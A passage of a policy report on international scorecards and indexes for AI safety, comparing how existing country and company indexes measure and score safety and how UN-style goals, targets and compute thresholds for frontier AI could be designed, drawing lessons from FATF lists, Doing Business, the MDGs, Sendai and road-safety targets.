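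The group that saw a rank of 30 gave answers about 1.1 points higher than the group that saw a rank of 130. The group that saw no rank answered almost the same as the group that saw 30, so most of the difference came from the bad rank putting investors off. Real investors have much more information than four economic facts and a rank, so the effect on actual investment is probably smaller.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, publishes a blacklist and a "grey list" of countries that fall short. Lawfare reports that it has a staff of only 65. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that banks and investors may restrict money to listed countries, giving them a reason to change their policies. She expects this when the listing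 body is credible and the countries compete for capital. In a talk at UCLA, she said that listed countries face delayed payments and higher costs.

Morse estimated that listing reduced international bank lending by about 14%, but missing economic data limited the estimate to 10 of the 47 listed countries. When the comparison includes all 47 and 88 countries that were never listed, the fall is less than 3% and could be due to chance. Listing also had no clear effect on foreign direct investment or World Bank aid. A newer statistical method also shows no clear fall in lending, but its margin of error is too wide to rule out a large one.

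Banks may have little use for the FATF lists because they have better information. Many pay specialist companies for detailed data on each client, and they consult dozens of other lists. Thirteen global banks drew up a standard questionnaire for assessing clients, and none of its 107 questions is about whether a country is on an FATF list.

Yet officials in many countries fear the lists and have changed their laws to avoid being listed. One official compared the prospect of blacklisting to "a gun to the head". A scorecard can therefore influence a government that expects investors to react, even if they don't. That influence might not last if governments learned that investors were paying little attention.

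### Threatened sanctions

Some scorecards carry formal penalties. Since 2004, countries with a poor grade on human trafficking have risked losing American aid, though the United States has often waived the penalty. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, uses other organisations' indicators to decide which countries qualify for its money.

The threat of losing aid does not seem to explain the trafficking results. Kelley and Simmons found that monitoring made new laws more likely even in countries that received no American aid, while aid without monitoring had little effect. Monitoring may have had a slightly larger effect where aid was larger, but the evidence is borderline. Countries that passed a law did not receive more aid afterwards.

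This does not prove that sanctions are useless, because countries may have feared other kinds of American retaliation. The FATF's call for countermeasures, its harshest step, has applied only to Iran and North Korea, so there are few cases to study. In general, a state or group of states that threatens sanctions must control something the rated country needs and be willing to withhold it.

### Do new laws improve results?

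Most of this research measures changes in laws and regulations, which are structural indicators. Effects on people's lives are harder to find. Some countries with low Doing Business ranks issued construction permits faster in practice than countries with higher ranks, because the ranking measured formal rules rather than what companies experienced.

Preliminary results in Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* show that terrorism was still rising in listed countries three years after the FATF listed them. This is weak evidence against the lists, since terrorism might have risen faster without them. But it does mean that a new law against terrorist financing is not proof of greater security.

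### Who would punish a low score for AI safety?

In a country that hosts frontier developers, pressure to improve a low grade would probably come from domestic critics and perhaps from officials' foreign colleagues. It is unlikely to come from investors, who can study AI companies directly, as banks study their clients, and would learn little about profits from a country's safety grade. A low grade might even attract developers if they took it as a sign of loose regulation. Some studies of earlier FATF lists found that money flowed into listed countries, possibly for a similar reason.

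Sanctions are also unlikely to work against the leading AI states. The United States could in principle tie another country's access to advanced chips to its safety record, but no other country could easily do the same to the United States. China would also be hard to threaten because it has a large economy and its own AI industry.

That leaves reputation and domestic politics. American journalists, campaigners and members of Congress could use a poor grade to demand new laws, while critics in China have much less freedom to do so. Both governments would also have to respect whoever gave the grades. American officials would probably dismiss low marks from the China-based World Internet Conference, and Chinese officials would probably dismiss those from an American charity. A UN body might have more credibility with both, but its members could press it to avoid harsh grades.

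Large states care about rankings to some extent. Vladimir Putin set a target of 20th place in Doing Business by 2018, and China led an effort to remove the rankings from the report. An AI scorecard could provoke a response like China's, because a powerful government may find it easier to attack a ranking than to change its policies.

A scorecard would probably have more influence on countries that do not host frontier developers but want to attract AI investment or be seen as responsible. Many of them could improve quickly, for example by setting up the stable incident reporting that most countries in the World Internet Conference's assessment lacked. Better reporting would help reveal failures in hospitals and power grids. It would do less to reduce the risk of losing control of frontier models, which depends mostly on a few companies and the governments that regulate them.

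The trafficking results also suggest that a scorecard that puts most countries in the middle would probably change little, while a clear failing grade for lacking a particular law or testing body would create more pressure. The World Internet Conference refuses to call its assessment a ranking, which may make it more acceptable to governments, but it also loses some of the pressure that made Doing Business influential.

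### Have AI scorecards changed anything yet?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades leading AI companies on safety, credits its index with some changes at those companies. This is weak evidence, because the institute has an interest in showing that its index works and the companies were also under pressure from regulators, customers and the press. The index covers only a handful of companies, so its effect is hard to separate from those pressures.

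The case would be stronger if a company adopted a measure soon after losing marks for lacking it, while similar companies outside the index did not. Internal documents or staff statements could also help, as Pakistan's press release did by showing that its ministry cared about the American grade.

There is even less evidence about how governments respond. The World Internet Conference's assessment is only months old, so countries have had little time to act on it, and there is no second round of grades to compare with the first.

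## What do existing AI safety indexes measure, and how do they score?

Existing AI safety indexes mostly measure whether laws, institutions and company policies exist. Few of their indicators measure harm. The indexes also use different indicators and combine them in different ways, so their results often differ. For example, Norway ranks first out of 135 countries in one index and 28th out of 40 in another.

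Most of these indexes rate countries. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries in November 2026. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) scores 135, and the *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) scores 40. The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), an offshoot from some of the same Beijing institutes, also covers 40 countries but concentrates on safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) instead grades nine leading AI companies.

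| Index | What it rates | Indicators | Evidence up to | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Internet Conference | 24 countries | 22, built from 130 yes-or-no questions | August 2026 | A level from S to D for each indicator, with no total |
| Adams and colleagues | 135 countries | 38 | September 2025 | A score out of 100 |
| Zeng and colleagues | 40 countries | 43 | March 2025 | A score out of 100 |
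| *Global Index for AI Safety* | 40 countries | 12 | February 2025 | A score out of 100 |
| Future of Life Institute | 9 companies | 37 | June 2026 | A grade from A+ to F |

### Turning yes-or-no answers into levels

Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge lead the programme behind the World Internet Conference assessment. For each country, the researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions from public sources such as laws, official announcements and membership lists. A rule counted only if it mentioned AI, so a general cybersecurity law did not count. A "no" means the researchers found no evidence, so secretive countries may look less prepared than they are.

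The researchers grouped the questions into 22 indicators and gave each country a level for each indicator, from S (the best) down to D. Indicator 1.4, for example, covers technical standards for AI. It has five questions:

- Has the country published national AI standards, including international ones that it adopted unchanged?
- Is it a participating member of the international committee on AI standards?
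- Does it have a scheme for certifying or testing AI?
- Has it published, revised or reviewed any AI standards since 2024?
- Does it have a public plan for developing AI standards?

| Level | What the country needs |
|---|---|
| S | All five |
| A | National standards and committee membership, plus at least one of the other three |
| B | National standards, plus at least one of the other four |
| C | National standards, committee membership, a certification scheme or a plan |
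| D | None of the things that would earn a C |

The researchers start at S, work down and stop at the first level whose conditions the country meets. The level therefore depends on which things a country has. A country with national standards, committee membership and a plan gets an A. One with committee membership, a certification scheme and a plan also earns three yeses, but it gets a C because a country without national standards cannot rise above C.

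Sixteen of the 24 countries scored S or A on this indicator. None of the five questions covers whether developers follow the standards or whether the standards make AI safer, and a government could earn an A largely through paperwork.

Some of the other indicators are much more demanding. To get an A for controlling how companies deploy AI, a country must show that a regulator has moved to suspend, withdraw or restrict an AI system since 2024. Only five countries met this test. The gap between sixteen and five therefore partly reflects how hard the tests are. The rule also means that a country where no system needed stopping cannot get an A.

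In the headline results, countries earned an S or A in 51% of the ratings for institutions and organisation, but in only 34% for technical safety and evaluation and 27% for accountability. These figures probably show that governments find it easier to create institutions than to test models, but they don't measure how much easier, because an A requires more under some indicators than others.

### Scoring countries out of 100

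Adams and colleagues, who work with the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, start from human rights. They use something close to the broad meaning of AI safety and add subjects such as the treatment of workers. Researchers in each country answered up to 382 questions about what the government and civil society had done between November 2023 and September 2025.

The index has five dimensions: inclusion, ethics and sustainability, labour and skills, trust and safety, and the government's own use of AI. The formula for each is:

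dimension score = 0.6 × AI policy + 0.1 × civil society + 0.3 × wider conditions

AI policy covers the government's laws, strategies and programmes, and binding laws earn more points than voluntary guidelines. Civil society mainly covers the work of campaign groups and charities. Scores for the wider conditions come from other organisations' data on subjects such as the rule of law and cybersecurity. A country's raw score is the average of its five dimension scores.

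The average final score is only about 35, with Norway highest at 75.3 and South Sudan lowest at 4.0. The index is also better than most at separating promises from action. The researchers found evidence of implementation in only 55% of the cases where a government had a policy on one of the subjects.

The last step is a penalty for governments that use AI in unacceptable ways, such as mass facial recognition or social scoring. Adams and colleagues count how many kinds of misuse their researchers documented and multiply the raw score accordingly:

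| Kinds of misuse documented | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.91 |
| 4 or more | 0.90 |

The Netherlands had the highest raw score, 77.2, but this penalty cut it by 10% and moved the country to fifth place. China's score was also cut by 10%. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that open countries may be at a disadvantage because their misuse is easier to discover, and that a government responsible for serious violations can still score fairly well. The multipliers make this second problem worse because they don't reflect how severe the misuse was, each further kind of misuse lowers the score by less than the one before, and no government can lose more than a tenth of its score.

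### Counting AI development as good governance

Zeng and colleagues score countries on four equally weighted areas: how developed the AI sector is, the environment for governing AI, the government's laws and policies, and how effective governance is. In the latest edition of their index, from July 2025, China overtook the United States to take first place. Zeng and colleagues attribute the American fall mainly to a more lenient approach to AI law, including the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI safety.

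The index's stated design principle is that "the level of governance should match the level of development", but its scoring does not test whether they match. Data centres, patents and private investment add to a country's score, so a country can rise by building more AI without governing it any better. An index that followed the principle would compare development with governance and lower the scores of countries where development was far ahead.

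The measures of "effectiveness" are also only loosely related to safety. They include public trust in AI, the share of AI researchers who are women, and the number of popular open models that a country's developers release. Anyone can download and modify an open model, which spreads the benefits of AI but also makes misuse harder to prevent. The World Internet Conference, by contrast, gives credit for rules on open models.

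The *Global Index for AI Safety* scores countries on AI incidents and cybersecurity, national safety institutes, laws and technical frameworks, safety research, international participation, and preparation for risks to humanity's survival. It leaves out the size of the AI industry. The United States scored 76.0, Britain 74.6 and China 72.7. Only 12 countries scored above 40, and the next highest scored 27.9.

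The score for existential risk depends partly on another index. Government planning makes up 60% of the score, and no country had any such planning. The other 40% comes from the Future of Life Institute's 2024 grades for companies. That index covered only American, British and Chinese companies, so the other 37 countries could not earn any of these marks, however careful their governments were. Britain's marks came from Google DeepMind, which is based in London but American-owned.

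### Grading companies

The Future of Life Institute collects evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The evidence includes company documents, news reports, test results and a survey that five of the companies answered.

Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each covering the domains they knew best. They gave each company one grade per domain and decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute converted the grades into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged the experts' grades in each domain and then averaged the six domain scores.

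| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Existential safety covers a company's plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), it was also the weakest domain, and no company scored above a D in it.

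Expert judgement can pick up changes that a yes-or-no question would miss. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all published or updated fuller safety frameworks before the 2026 edition. An indicator that counted published frameworks would have shown only progress, but the institute found that over the same period all four companies weakened or dropped promises to pause development on their own if their models became too dangerous.

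Outsiders cannot check a company's grade, because the institute keeps the reviewers' individual grades confidential and nobody outside the panel knows how much weight each reviewer gave to each indicator. A grade can also change because the panel or the indicators changed. In 2026 the institute added one reviewer and two indicators, on major safety incidents and military use. The institute has to assume that companies' official statements are true, and it cannot assess things that they rarely disclose, such as how well they protect their models from theft.

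### How much do the indexes say about harm?

Most of the World Internet Conference's 130 questions are structural, and some are about process, such as whether a regulator has acted. None is about how much harm AI caused. Adams and colleagues examine process more closely by looking for evidence that governments carry out their policies, but they do not measure whether the policies reduce harm.

The two Beijing country indexes count AI incidents. Zeng and colleagues use the number of recorded incidents and its ratio to the size of the economy, then subtract the resulting score from 100. This is an outcome indicator, but it may measure reporting as much as harm. A country with a free press and an active incident database could score worse than one where nobody investigates, and a government that improved its reporting could lower its own score.

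Of the existing indexes, the Future of Life Institute's comes closest to measuring how AI systems behave. Its domain on current harms covers serious incidents involving each company's products and uses four sets of safety tests, which check, for example, whether a model refuses dangerous requests. But a good test result does not prove that a model is harmless in use. The institute treats the tests as a minimum and acknowledges that they miss harms such as self-harm linked to chatbots and damage to education.

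Index makers have a practical reason to rely on documents, since it may take years and a police investigation to establish that an AI system contributed to a death. But a high score in most of these indexes is much stronger evidence that a country or company has prepared for danger than that people there are safer.

### Who is doing the rating?

Yi Zeng leads the AGILE Index, co-leads the World Internet Conference's programme, signed the introduction to the *Global Index for AI Safety* and sits on the Future of Life Institute's panel. Few specialists have his experience, but his involvement in all four means they are not independent assessments, even when they agree, for example, that planning for existential risk is poor everywhere.

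The Chinese government funded the AGILE Index, which ranked China first. That funding is a reason to check the result but not to dismiss it, since the repeal of the American executive order was a real change in policy. Chinese institutions also do not always favour China. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026) describes a Chinese index that ranked the United States first.

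The index by Adams and colleagues received funding from the Canadian and British governments and rates both. Canada ranked 25th and Britain seventh, and there is no sign that either government influenced its score. The index is more clearly biased by its authors' values, because they openly treat AI governance as a question of human rights.

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI risk, and some of its indicators reflect its views. One measures whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Another measures whether the company answered the institute's survey. A company could therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy or not answering its survey, even though neither makes the company's models more dangerous.

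Published scoring rules give some protection against bias in whoever makes an index. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent all contributed to the World Internet Conference's report, but anyone who doubts China's level for AI standards can look up the five answers behind it. Readers can't check a grade from the Future of Life Institute in this way.

### Why do the rankings disagree?

The country rankings differ far too much for measurement error to be the main explanation:

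| Country | Place in Adams and colleagues, out of 135 | Place in the *Global Index for AI Safety*, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 28 |
| Ireland | 3 | 29 |
| United Kingdom | 7 | 2 |
| United States | 27 | 1 |
| South Korea | 37 | 4 |
| Singapore | 40 | 6 |
| China | 42 | 3 |

Countries score higher on the *Global Index for AI Safety* if they have a national safety institute, produce a lot of research and join international initiatives. Norway had no such institute, and the index lists it as taking part in only one of ten initiatives. Adams and colleagues give more weight to rights and general good government, and they gave Norway 94 out of 100 for wider conditions.

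The gap between the United States and China in Adams and colleagues' index shows how much depends on these choices. Before penalties, the United States scored 57.4 and China 48.4. Their scores break down as follows:

| Part of the score | Weight | United States | China | Contribution to the American lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI policy | 60% | 51.1 | 50.9 | 0.1 points |
| Civil society | 10% | 48.1 | 33.3 | 1.5 points |
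| Wider conditions | 30% | 73.0 | 48.5 | 7.3 points |

The United States and China were almost level on AI policy itself. Nearly all of the American lead came from general conditions such as democracy and the rule of law. Those conditions may well matter for safe AI, since a free press can expose failures and a court can order a remedy. But the total score would mislead a reader who wanted to know which government had better rules for AI, because it put the United States clearly ahead. On the trust and safety dimension, China led by 64 to 59.

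Country ratings are also a poor guide to the companies based there. Adams and colleagues place France fourth, partly because they count the EU's AI Act as binding law for every EU member they assessed, but Mistral, which is based in Paris, came last in the Future of Life Institute's index. The United States is home to both the highest-graded company, Anthropic, and one of the three that failed, xAI. The risk of losing control of a frontier model probably depends more on the company's own precautions than on the national average.

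### How a composite score works

A composite index combines several indicators into one number. Its maker has to put the indicators on a common scale, weight them and choose how to average them, and each of these steps can change the ranking.

The first step is normalisation. An index might include a number of patents, a percentage of the public and a yes-or-no answer, which nobody can add together as they stand. One common method gives the lowest country 0 and the highest 100:

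score = 100 × (value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

Another measures how far a country is from the average. Zeng and colleagues start from this formula, cut off any result below 0 or above 100, and adjust some indicators further to deal with extreme values:

score = 50 + 25 × (value − average) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation is a measure of how widely the countries differ. Suppose three countries employ 10, 20 and 300 people to test AI models:

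| Testers | Score from lowest to highest | Score from the average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 31 |
| 20 | 3 | 33 |
| 300 | 100 | 85 |

The smallest country looks weak under both methods, but much weaker under one than the other. Both methods also have a flaw that would be serious for global targets, which are meant to record shared progress. If every country doubled its number of testers, none of these scores would change, because each score depends only on how a country compares with the rest. A framework could avoid this by fixing the ends of the scale in advance, for example at 0 and 500 testers. The World Internet Conference's levels also avoid it, because every country could in principle reach S.

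The second step is to choose weights. Many index makers use equal weights because these seem neutral, but each indicator's share of the total score then depends on how they group the indicators. Zeng and colleagues group 17 topics into four areas, average the topics within each area, then average the areas. AI legislation is one of seven topics in the area for laws and policies, so it counts for a seventh of a quarter, or 3.6%, of the total. AI infrastructure, such as data centres and supercomputers, is one of three topics in its area and counts for 8.3%. Infrastructure therefore has more than twice the weight of legislation, though Zeng and colleagues may not have intended this.

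Adams and colleagues' index has similar quirks. It gives policies on AI safety and security 3% of the raw score, the same weight as a country's share of low-carbon energy. The environment is a legitimate concern in a broad index, but a government seeking advice on frontier AI could easily misread the total score.

The third step is to choose an average. The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by how many there are. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes a root, which for two scores is the square root:

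arithmetic mean = (a + b) ÷ 2

geometric mean = √(a × b)

Consider two invented countries. Country A has excellent laws but hardly tests any models, while Country B is mediocre at both:

| | Laws and institutions | Model testing | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 95 | 20 | 57.5 | 43.6 |
| Country B | 55 | 50 | 52.5 | 52.4 |

On the same data, Country A scores higher with the arithmetic mean and Country B scores higher with the geometric mean. The arithmetic mean counts a point gained on any measure equally, so excellent laws can make up for poor testing. The geometric mean gives more credit for improving a low score. If Country A raised its testing score from 20 to 30, its arithmetic mean would rise by 5 points and its geometric mean by almost 10.

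The choice between an arithmetic and a geometric mean depends on whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Good laws cannot do much about a dangerous ability that nobody has tested for, which favours the geometric mean for AI safety. However, Adams and colleagues, Zeng and colleagues and the Future of Life Institute all use arithmetic means. One drawback of the geometric mean is that a single zero makes the overall score zero. If the institute used it and counted each F as zero, six of its nine companies would score zero overall, and the index would no longer distinguish Meta from Mistral.

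### Should a framework have a single score?

The main argument for a single score is that people notice it. Hardly anyone will read 130 answers about each of 24 countries, but a journalist can report a rank in one sentence. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance put China's rank in its headline. A politician can also promise a better rank, as Modi did with Doing Business. A single score can also help with fairness, since it stops a government from quoting only the indicators it does well on.

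One argument against a single score is that it hides value judgements. How much weight to give democracy relative to model testing is a political choice, but a total makes it look like a measurement. Even Adams and colleagues, who publish a total, mostly describe their findings without scores. They prefer statements such as how many countries have rules on children's rights, because turning evidence into scores involves choices that readers may not see. Such statements are also more useful to a minister, who cannot tell from a score of 53 what to do next.

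For AI safety, the more serious problem is that a total score can hide a critical weakness. Anthropic has the best overall grade, a C+, helped by a B+ for sharing information, but its grade for existential safety is a D+. Someone worried about losing control of advanced AI needs to know about the D+, because openness about other subjects would not make up for a failure to keep control. Similarly, a country could have a high total score but no legal power to stop the release of a dangerous model.

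The World Internet Conference avoids both problems by not adding its levels into a total, but it gets somewhat less attention as a result. The Future of Life Institute compromises by printing the domain grades below the overall grade, though news reports may mention only the overall grade.

A better headline might be each company's lowest domain grade. Anthropic and OpenAI would then get a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six an F. This would be just as easy to report and would draw attention to the most dangerous weakness. But it would give companies no credit for improving anything else, so the other grades would still have to appear beside it.

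Global goals need a total score less than a commercial or campaigning index does. Each target has its own indicator and deadline, so a government can be on track for one and failing another. To calculate a total, diplomats would have to agree how many points a national testing body is worth compared with a law on reporting incidents. They would probably find it easier to agree on the two targets separately.

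## What could AI safety goals and targets commit countries to?

Governments could commit to numerical targets and deadlines for testing frontier models, reporting serious incidents and building public bodies that can do both. Targets suit this kind of work, as they suited AIDS treatment, but they are a poor way to stop a company from building a model that is too dangerous to release. That requires a limit that binds every developer and that rival states can verify.

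### Putting a number in a target

Fewer than a third of the SDG targets specify an amount to achieve. According to the IAEG-SDGs, this came about because statisticians had no formal role in the negotiations, although they advised the negotiators to make targets quantifiable and sent them 29 technical notes. Once states had agreed on the wording, nobody could change it, so the statisticians had to fit indicators to it. Some targets cover so many subjects that no single indicator can capture them.

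An AI target written in the same style might read: "By 2030, substantially strengthen the testing of advanced AI." A government that hired two more testers could say it had complied. To make the target measurable, negotiators would have to answer several questions:

| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Which systems? | New frontier models that developers release |
| Who tests them? | A body that the developer neither owns nor pays |
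| What for? | Severe misuse and loss of control |
| How many, and from what baseline? | All of them, up from 40% in 2027 (an invented figure) |
| By when? | Before release, for every release from January 2030 |

The target would then read: "From January 2030, an independent body tests every new frontier model for severe misuse and loss of control before release, up from 40% in 2027." Its indicator would be:

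share tested = (frontier models independently tested before release ÷ frontier models released) × 100

If developers released 25 models in a year and independent bodies tested 10 of them, the share would be 40%.

The new wording is harder to agree on, since the United States and China could both sign up to "stronger testing" without agreeing on which bodies are independent. The formula also leaves out models that a company uses only internally. Negotiators could debate that gap and close it, whereas the vague version would hide it. The new wording does not address the quality of the tests.

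Countries can still make real progress when targets are vague. The Sendai Framework, which governments agreed in 2015 to reduce losses from disasters, has seven targets and 38 indicators. *Indicators and their linkages to the SDGs*, from the UN's disaster office (UNDRR), lists the targets. None gives an amount, and six use the word "substantially". The target on deaths is only a lower average rate in 2020–2030 than in 2005–2015.

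According to UNDRR's *Sendai Framework Monitor data and analytics* (2026), the average rate of deaths and missing people from disasters fell by 65%, from 2.12 per 100,000 in 2005–2014 to 0.75 in 2016–2025, which is substantial by any standard. The target on people affected by disasters is clearly going badly, since an earlier UNDRR count showed a rise of 71%. The lack of a numerical threshold would matter more if deaths had fallen by only 10%, because governments could then have argued indefinitely about whether they had met the target.

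The size of the fall in the Sendai death rate also depends on the baseline. The earlier count put the rate for 2005–2014 at 1.62, not 2.12, which would make the fall to 0.75 a drop of 54% rather than 65%. The figures also exclude COVID-19, the deadliest disaster of the period, although the framework covers biological hazards. An AI framework could likewise exclude a catastrophe and go on reporting improvement, so its targets should state in advance which events count.

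### Percentages, points and fixed levels

A precise target can still be unfair. Easterly (2009), in *How the Millennium Development Goals are Unfair to Africa*, argued that the arithmetic of the MDGs made African successes look like failures. He compared two hypothetical cuts in poverty:

| | Poverty before | Poverty after | Absolute fall | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America | 10% | 5% | 5 points | 50% |
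| Africa | 50% | 35% | 15 points | 30% |

Africa lifts three times as large a share of its population out of poverty as Latin America does, but only Latin America meets the MDG target of halving the poverty rate. Economic growth widens the gap. In Easterly's simulation, 1% growth reduces the poverty rate by about 0.5% in the poorest countries and 4% in the richest.

Other MDG targets set the same level for every country, such as primary schooling for all children, and this penalised the countries that started furthest behind. *The Trouble with the MDGs* (Clemens, Kenny and Moss, 2004) compared the MDG targets with past rates of progress. A typical country that started with half its children enrolled in primary school took 22 years to reach 70% and almost 58 years to reach 90%. Burkina Faso was expanding its schools faster than today's rich countries did in the 19th century, but was still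 certain to miss the target. A typical country took about 40 years to cut infant mortality by two-thirds, while the MDGs allowed 25 years for the same cut in child mortality.

Easterly accepts that the goals brought Africa more attention and aid. Ambitious targets may have been useful for that purpose even though they were a bad measure of performance. He objects that the UN and the World Bank used them both to attract support and to measure performance.

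He also found that the result can depend on whether a target counts successes or failures. The MDG on water counted people without clean water. Africa was falling behind other developing regions on that measure, but catching up in the percentage of people who had clean water. The same thing could happen with AI testing. Take two invented countries:

| | Share of models tested | Relative rise in tested share | Relative fall in untested share |
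|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | From 20% to 40% | 100% | 25% |
| Country B | From 80% to 90% | 13% | 50% |

Country A would meet a target to double the share of models tested, while Country B would miss it by a long way. Only Country B would meet a target to halve the untested share.

Easterly argues that the right measure depends on whether each further gain is worth the same. A fixed level makes most sense for frontier models, because an untested model can do as much damage in a country that has improved as in one that hasn't. But a fixed level for building up public institutions would repeat the mistake of the MDGs. If every country had to have an expert AI testing body by 2030, the poorest would fail however quickly they progressed.

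Clemens and colleagues recommend targets that vary by country, take past performance into account and focus on intermediate steps. Governments could set themselves easy targets under this approach. AI also has too little history to show what a normal pace would be, so the first targets would be partly guesswork.

### The promise to halve road deaths

SDG target 3.6 was to halve the number of deaths and injuries from road accidents by 2020, according to WHO. Governments missed it badly. Deaths fell by only 5% after 2010, to 1.19 million a year, according to the United Nations' *Improving global road safety* (2026). In September 2020, the General Assembly set the same target for 2030.

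The new target looks likely to fail too. iRAP's *WHO new data*, from a charity that rates the safety of roads, gives 2021 as the baseline and reports 1.16 million deaths in 2025. Halving 1.19 million deaths in nine years required a fall of about 7.4% a year:

1.19 million × (1 − 0.074)^9 ≈ 0.595 million

If the 2021 and 2025 estimates are comparable, deaths actually fell by about 0.6% a year. They would now have to fall by 12.5% a year to reach the target.

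The road safety target is for the number of deaths, but its official indicator is the death rate per person, which makes progress look better. Global NCAP's *WHO reports road safety progress as global leaders adopt new Declaration* explains that between 2011 and 2025 the rate fell by 21% and the number of deaths by 9%. The difference comes from population growth of about 15%. WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally* (2026) reports the 21% fall in the rate as a fall in deaths.

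For AI the gap could be much wider, because use can grow far faster than population. If people gave AI agents ten times as many tasks and the rate of serious failures per task halved, the number of serious failures would rise fivefold. A rate is useful for judging whether the technology is getting safer, but a target for severe harm should use the number of events, because the total harm people suffer depends on how many events occur.

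The road target was achievable in some countries. Ten, including Denmark, Japan and Russia, halved their road deaths between 2010 and 2021, and another 35 cut them by 30% to 49%. Governments also knew what worked, such as lower speeds and motorcycle helmets. But a numerical target, a deadline and known remedies were not enough to make most governments act.

Governments responded in July 2026 with the United Nations' *Progress declaration of the high-level meeting on improving global road safety* (2026), which commits them to national targets, a lead agency with its own budget, and data systems that start with basic indicators. AI targets could begin with similar commitments to action, which are easier to check than a fall in risk and give a particular official a task.

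### Who would have to meet the targets?

Every country has roads and disasters, but very few have frontier AI developers. The nine companies that the Future of Life Institute grades are based in the United States, China, Britain and France. If governments agreed that 95% of UN members should require independent testing of frontier models, the world could meet that target without covering any of these companies, because the 189 members where none of them is based make up 98% of the total. Sendai uses the same kind of count for countries that have a disaster strategy.

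A better target would count developers or models and make the host government accountable for the result. Companies cannot vote in the General Assembly or present a national review, but governments can regulate them. The target would need a rule for foreign-owned developers such as Google DeepMind, because Britain and the United States could otherwise each leave responsibility to the other.

The text should also say whether a target applies to the world or to each country. Easterly notes Vandemoortele's protest that the MDGs were meant only for the world as a whole. International agencies applied them to regions and countries anyway, which is why Africa was said to be failing to meet them.

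Making host governments responsible would give each of them great power over the framework. The General Assembly adopted the 2026 road safety declaration by 162 votes to one, with only the United States opposed. The United Nations reports that the United States objected to "mandate creep that has eroded the credibility of this institution". The road target can survive American opposition because 92% of road deaths happen in low- and middle-income countries. An AI target would lose much of its purpose if the United States opposed it, since five of the nine companies are American or American-owned.

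Countries without frontier developers could take on different duties, such as reporting AI incidents and keeping hospitals and power grids running when AI systems fail. Richer countries could promise to help pay for this work.

### A date or a level of capability?

Governments could tie a duty to what AI models can do rather than to a fixed date, because AI could become far more dangerous before that date arrives. A fixed date suits a problem like maternal mortality, where the danger in 2030 will be much the same as it is today. For AI, a duty could be: "Before any developer releases a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, its government has the legal power to stop the release."

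Proposals for AI treaties already use triggers of this kind. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed several proposals, most of which would regulate models above a threshold of training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, and inspectors can measure compute because it depends on physical chips from a few suppliers. However, the thresholds range from 10^21 calculations in one proposed treaty to 10^25 in another plan, a ten-thousandfold difference. The EU's AI Act also uses 10^25, and President Biden's repealed executive order used 10^26.

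Any fixed threshold also goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. An ability that takes 10^26 calculations today would take an eighth of that in three years:

10^26 ÷ 2^3 = 1.25 × 10^25

A rule that applied only from 10^26 would then not cover the model. Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who want to revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. The UN took almost two years after adopting the SDGs to adopt their indicators, so a UN framework would have to let a smaller technical body set and revise the threshold.

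Testing for the dangerous ability itself would avoid this problem, but a pass would be hard to interpret. A model that fails a biology test is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. A pass could therefore start a long argument about whether the duty applied. The developer would usually see the result first, and would have a commercial reason to dispute it.

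Governments could combine a date with a trigger, as in "by the end of 2029, or before the release of the first model above the threshold, whichever comes first." The date would stop them from waiting for proof of danger, and the trigger would bring the deadline forward if AI progressed faster than expected. They could also set early dates for basic institutions. The Sendai Framework gave governments until 2020 to adopt disaster strategies and until 2030 to meet its other targets. The number of countries with a national strategy rose from 57 in 2015 to 129 in a later UNDRR count.

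### Severe risks only, or everyday harms and access too?

A short list of severe risks would be easier to turn into targets. Scholefield and colleagues leave out inequality, jobs and the environment because compute thresholds and model audits do little about them. The IAEG-SDGs conclude that the SDGs' long list of 169 targets overburdened national statistical offices and risked diluting attention.

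But many developing countries care more about access to AI and protection from everyday harms, priorities that India's minister emphasized in his foreword to Bengio and colleagues' assessment. A framework focused on a few companies in four countries would give these governments little reason to vote for it or collect data for it. They could also fairly object that a safety framework should address fraud against their citizens.

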